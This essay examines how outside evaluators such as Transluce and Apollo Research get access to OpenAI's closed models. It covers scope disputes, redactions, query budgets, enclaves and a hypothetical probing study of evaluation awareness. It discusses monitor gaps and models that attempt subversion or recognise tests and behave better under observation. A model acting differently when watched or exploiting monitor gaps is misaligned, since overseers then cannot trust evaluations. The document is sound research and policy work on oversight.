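Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, though readers may find it hard to judge a refusal without knowing what the missing evidence would have shown.

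Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics also noted that the programme gave assessors less access than Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo Research can talk. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

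Von Arx objects that assessors learn from employees what they have missed. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor failed to cover one internal tool. An assessor who has never heard of the tool won't ask for its records, however good their access to everything else. The engineer might be reluctant to mention the gap if the company has to know about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI also has a procedure, which it calls attestation, for confirming things that assessors learn informally. Attestation here means a formal statement from the company, not hardware attestation.

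Apollo Research needs such a statement, or independent evidence, before it can publish anything based on a conversation with an employee. In the monitor example, it could report the gap if OpenAI confirmed it or the monitoring records showed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule has some merit because an employee's casual remark can be mistaken, but it also lets a company keep an accurate remark out of a report when no records support it.

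The dispute over scope became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

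The word "initial" in that reply may mean that OpenAI plans to widen the access later. OpenAI's description in November did divide the assessment into stages, but the access it listed for the first stage already included several models and checkpoints, evaluation results and monitoring systems. That is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

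The narrower scope would leave most of Apollo Research's four claims untested. Records from one part of training can help show whether that part rewarded subversion. But they don't cover how models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them, so they can't support the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale also called the access insufficient to assess the claims in a memo.

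A larger sample from the same records would not solve the problem. Suppose Apollo Research read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from one part of training and found no subversion. If a fraction p of all the transcripts in that part contained subversion, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)^1,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so Apollo Research could be fairly confident that the true rate in that part of training was below 0.3%. With 10,000 transcripts, the figure would be 0.03%. In both cases, it would still know nothing about the rate in other runs or when employees use the finished model. If employees used a model a million times a month, even a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 attempts at subversion a month.

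According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate leading models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo Research. This argument depends on those organisations having enough access to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

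As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating, so it is too early to call the assessment a failure. But the dispute shows why the right to speak publicly about restrictions matters, because without it Apollo Research might have had to choose between staying silent and leaving. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

### What redactions can hide

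Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will receive it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has a similar arrangement. Under its terms, OpenAI also may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion.

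Suppose an assessor found that one of OpenAI's tests missed 30 of 100 deceptive answers. The assessor could report the 30% miss rate, but OpenAI might ask the assessor to leave out the answers because they showed the model's raw reasoning. Readers couldn't tell whether the 30 answers were serious lies or harmless exaggerations. The assessor could say that a redaction had weakened the evidence, and readers would have to decide how far to trust the assessor.

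The redaction in this example serves a legitimate purpose, because raw reasoning helps competitors. One remedy is to send Transluce's unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, as will happen here, so that its members can check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing. However, the members sit on the board of the foundation connected with the company, and the public has to rely on them to act.

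The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could matter more than the redactions. If some of the worst risks arise from internal use, as Apollo Research argues, the public report will omit results on the models for which outside scrutiny is most valuable. The committee would learn of a serious problem, but customers, regulators and other researchers would not hear of it from Transluce unless the agreement changed.

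Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare programmes and see, for example, which developers allow results on internal models. For now, comparisons depend on how much each assessor chooses to announce.

### Few people can take part

Four organisations are a small part of the field. University researchers often have to teach, so they can't easily spend four months in a company's offices, and groups in other countries may need visas. OpenAI chooses the organisations and approves Transluce's staff one by one. It could leave out a persistent critic without giving a reason, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so for security or because it disliked the critic's conclusions.

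Errors are harder to catch when few teams have access. If Goodfire reports that a feature in a closed OpenAI model signals deception, another team can't repeat the analysis unless OpenAI invites it too. A remote service that returned only summary statistics would allow shallower research, but dozens of teams could use it and check one another's results. On-site work is therefore a poor replacement for remote access, even if it is better for studies that need individual activations.

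The programmes are also short. Transluce describes its six-week assessment as a first step and intends to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller one based on broader and deeper access. Six weeks may be enough to review a selection of tests, but it leaves little time for an assessor to learn the company's software, request missing records, appeal against a refusal and still finish the analysis.

### The EU code and three levels of access

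Outside rules could take some of these decisions away from developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for independent outside evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks. It makes exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safety measures.

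The code leaves the choice of safeguards fairly open. A company can provide this access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware that it supplies. The company also must not train its models on an evaluator's tests without permission, but evaluators have only its promise for this, without the technical protection of an enclave.

How deep the access has to be is less clear. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They also found no common framework for describing how much access an evaluator has, and propose three levels:

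| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

At the third level, an evaluator would have access to the model's internals and learn a good deal about how the developer built and tested it.

OpenAI's assessors don't fit neatly into these levels. Transluce will receive far more information than an ordinary tester, including safety documents and unpublished tests, but its terms don't mention activations or gradients. Goodfire has white-box access but a narrower task. A label such as AL2 would hide what is unusual about each, so grading the two columns separately would be more informative.

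A minimum level of access would give evaluators a standard to cite when a developer offers less. It would settle only part of a dispute like Apollo Research's, because a developer could meet it by granting full white-box access to just one part of one training run. A rule would also have to state which models, stages of training and internal uses the access covers.

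## How do the safeguards work together in a single study?

No public study of a closed model's internals appears to have combined several of the technical safeguards. A hypothetical study can still show where they would help or hinder one another.

In this hypothetical study, an outside team wants to know whether a closed model internally represents that someone is testing it. A model that recognises tests may behave better during them than in ordinary use. The model's text output can't settle the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. So a model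 that mentions tests less may notice them more often. Asking the model during the test doesn't help, because the question changes the prompt.

### The model, the prompts and three arrangements

The model is the terabyte model from earlier sections, with 100 layers and 20 KB per activation. The team could study it in three ways:

- Through a remote interface, it chooses from a list of permitted functions and receives rounded averages over at least 1,000 texts, up to a total of 1 MB.
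- In an enclave, it runs code that both sides have approved, and only the team sees the prompts and results. Neither enclave pilot tried a model this large.
- On site, it works in the developer's offices on the developer's devices, and the developer reviews the report.

The team has to choose its prompts carefully. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters to tell benchmark questions from users' requests. When another model rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests because it had learned to recognise the format. A second probe, trained on tests and ordinary requests in both benchmark-style and free-form formats, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. However, all the free-form "tests" were opening lines from one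 collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

The hypothetical team therefore uses four groups of prompts: tests and ordinary requests, each in benchmark format and in free form. It takes 1,000 prompts per group for training and another 1,000 for testing, or 8,000 in all.

### Exploring the activations

On site, the team can look at every activation. Fifty prompts of 100 tokens each produce 500,000 activations, or 10 GB, and none of them has to leave the building.

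Through the remote interface, the team can ask how far apart the average activations for tests and ordinary requests are at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. The answer is 100 numbers, one per layer, totaling 200 bytes. This also reveals how many layers the model has, unless the developer merges them into blocks.

The enclave could return the same 200 bytes. The team can write other analyses, but someone has to approve each one. If a review takes two days, ten analyses submitted one after another spend 20 days in review.

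### Training the probe

The server trains a probe at each layer ten times, each time on a different random sample of the training prompts. For each probe, it reports the share of each group that the probe classifies as a test. It does the same for two controls: random directions and probes trained on shuffled labels. For the probes and both controls, across 100 layers, ten repeats and four groups, that makes 12,000 numbers, or 24 KB. Exporting just the last token's activations for all 8,000 prompts would take 16 GB.

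As a third control, the team can measure how well prompt length separates the groups, which requires no access to the model. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They trained 480 probes, six for each of the model's 80 layers. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for random directions.

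Even a successful probe would not fully answer the question. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In the main setting, the symbol appeared in answers to 99.7% of questions from the MMLU benchmark, 14.8% of real users' prompts and only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The source of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the model classifies it as a test.

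Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the activations with ten probes and two other methods, but none worked reliably. They had built all twelve on the original model rather than the retrained one, which may have made the task harder. Still, the hypothetical team could conclude only that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary requests, not that the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. More data would not fix this. On site, the team could ask the developer to train a copy of the model to produce such a symbol. Donnelly and colleagues used 164,470 invented documents to do this, plus further training to stop the model from discussing the test.

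### Intervening on the direction

Next, the team asks the server to add the probe's direction to the model's activations at each combination of 20 layers and ten strengths, and to do the same with a random direction. Each of these 400 settings runs on 1,000 prompts. A second model, the judge, scores every answer for signs that the first model treats the prompt as a test. For each setting, the server returns the average score, the standard deviation and the share of empty answers. That makes 1,200 numbers, or 2.4 KB.

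The team needs the share of empty answers because strong interventions can break a model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. An empty answer shows no sign of test awareness, so it would lower the average and could hide a real effect. These researchers could see the empty answers and exclude them, but a team that received only averages would not know about them.

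Their results also show why the intervention is worth running. In six open models, the probes separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but they barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Pushing the activations towards "test" nevertheless raised the judge's average score in most of the models they steered, by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

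The judge has to run next to the model, because sending all 400,000 answers to an outside judge, at 300 tokens each, could release up to 250 MB of information. In the enclave, the judge would have to be a model the team could load there, such as an open one.

### Checking surprising cases

Suppose the probe classifies 80 of the 1,000 ordinary free-form requests as tests. Nguyen and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring examples in their data, and found that the probe classified some users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

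On site, the hypothetical team could do the same, token by token. In the enclave, an approved function could return the index numbers of the 40 most extreme prompts out of 4,000, and the team could look up those prompts in its own files. Each index number takes 12 bits, so the answer is 60 bytes. The remote interface would return only counts for, say, 20 categories, which take 40 bytes.

If the only thing the flagged requests had in common were placeholder names such as "John Doe", someone reading 40 prompts would probably notice, but a team that received counts for maths, code and 18 other subjects would not, unless it had thought of placeholder names beforehand.

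A researcher who found faulty prompts would normally remove them and run the test again. But an attacker could isolate a single text by comparing two averages over nearly the same texts, so the remote team would have to replace the whole group with 1,000 new prompts.

### Publishing the result

After using the remote interface, the team can publish its code, prompts and figures. Another approved team can then repeat the queries for as long as the developer keeps the model and the probe available. If the server stores its answers, repeating a query only confirms that the published number is the one the server gave, so a real replication needs new prompts.

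The probe disappears when the enclave stops. For others to repeat the result, the team would have to publish the training code, the random seeds and the signed attestation report, so that a second enclave could train the same probe on the same weights. On-site results are the hardest to repeat, because only invited teams have access. The developer may also restrict what the team publishes, as OpenAI does with Transluce.

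| Stage | Remote interface | Enclave with approved code | On site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Averages only, 200 bytes | Code review, 200 bytes per analysis | Vetting and contract, nothing leaves |
| Training the probe | Probe stays on the server, 24 KB | Probe stays in the enclave, 24 KB | Nothing leaves |
| Intervening | Permitted functions, 2.4 KB | Code review, 2.4 KB | Nothing leaves |
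| Surprising cases | Counts by category, 40 bytes | 40 index numbers, 60 bytes | Team reads everything, nothing leaves |
| Publishing | No further data | Attestation report, a few KB | Report, after the developer's review |
| Total data received | 27 KB | About 30 KB | The report, and what people remember |
| Can the developer see the test? | Yes | The code, but not the prompts | Yes |
| Who can repeat it? | Approved teams | Teams with access to an enclave | Invited teams |

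Through the remote interface, the team receives little more data than one complete activation contains, and uses less than 3% of its budget. The ban on individual results limits this study far more than the budget does. The enclave gives the best balance in theory, but only if reviewers work quickly. A developer could also combine arrangements by letting the team explore on site and then run the final tests through the remote interface, where other teams could repeat them.

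### What changes when safeguards combine

If an enclave hides the team's queries from the developer, the developer cannot log them or look for systematic patterns in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that software might one day detect extraction from such patterns, but they also want evaluators to be able to keep their tests private.

A third party could hold the logs instead, as on an ordinary server. The code inside the enclave would encrypt each log entry with the third party's key, send it, and wait for a receipt before releasing the answer. The developer would see only how many bytes left the enclave. This log could be more trustworthy than an ordinary one, because attestation covers the logging code, so nobody could make it skip an entry without changing its hash. But the third party would hold every evaluator's private tests, which would make it an attractive target.

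Code review enforces the list of permitted functions, and the list makes review quicker. The hypothetical study needs only about five functions, and once a reviewer has approved them, all 400 interventions can run without another review.

Suppose the team also wants to know how often the probe detects a "test" in the developer's private customer conversations. The noise levels used earlier would make a yes-or-no answer about one conversation useless, but they would change the share among 100,000 conversations by only about 0.01 percentage points.

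Query budgets can make it harder to collect enough data for good statistics. The steering experiments by Heidari and colleagues took 3,380 runs of 1,000 prompts each, about 3.4 million answers in total. A cap of a million queries would have stopped them less than a third of the way through, even though the results, released as one 16-bit average per run, would have fitted in 7 KB.

A tight cap on bytes can weaken a study in a similar way. With only 10 KB for training the probe, the hypothetical team would have to cut its ten repeats to four or drop both controls, and the result would be less convincing. The server could avoid this by returning only the mean and standard deviation of the ten repeats, which would take 4.8 KB instead of 24 KB. A privacy budget can also weaken the result. To report ten repeats on the same conversations without raising the total ε, the server would have to add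 about three times as much noise to each.

### A layered system for cancer data

The British government has tested a similar combination outside AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS) describes the pilot in *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025). England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute wanted to study very rare childhood tumours, some of which affect fewer than two children per million each year. Neither side wanted to send patient records abroad. The system worked in four steps:

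1. Researchers chose from fixed types of query, such as counts, means and histograms.
2. Each side ran the approved script behind its own firewall and sent out only encrypted totals.
3. An enclave decrypted the totals and added them up, so neither side saw the other's numbers.
4. The system added noise with ε = 1 to each combined figure and hid any result below 5.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose England had three cases of some tumour and the US had nine. England's count would be too small to release on its own, but the combined count of 12 could be released with typical noise of about 1.4. Without the enclave, each side would have to add noise before sharing its count, which would raise the noise in the total to 2.

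In *Governance lessons from the UK-US PETs Pilot for cancer research* (2026), GDS reports that pooling the data led to fewer hidden results and cut the standard deviation of some statistics by roughly half. Approval took two months, compared with more than a year for a typical international cancer study. GDS attributes this partly to dummy data, which let the legal and technical reviews run in parallel, and to publishing ε and the minimum count, which gave reviewers concrete numbers to examine. This is the organisers' own account of a single project, so it is modest evidence that the technology shortened approval. Two months would be too long for an evaluator who gets a model a week before its release, unless the two sides had agreed on the functions and limits in advance.

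GDS mentions no cap on total privacy loss. If each figure is released at ε = 1, a patient counted once in each of 20 tables could have a total ε of 20 under the basic composition rule. A developer that copied the design for a closed model would also need a separate limit for the weights.
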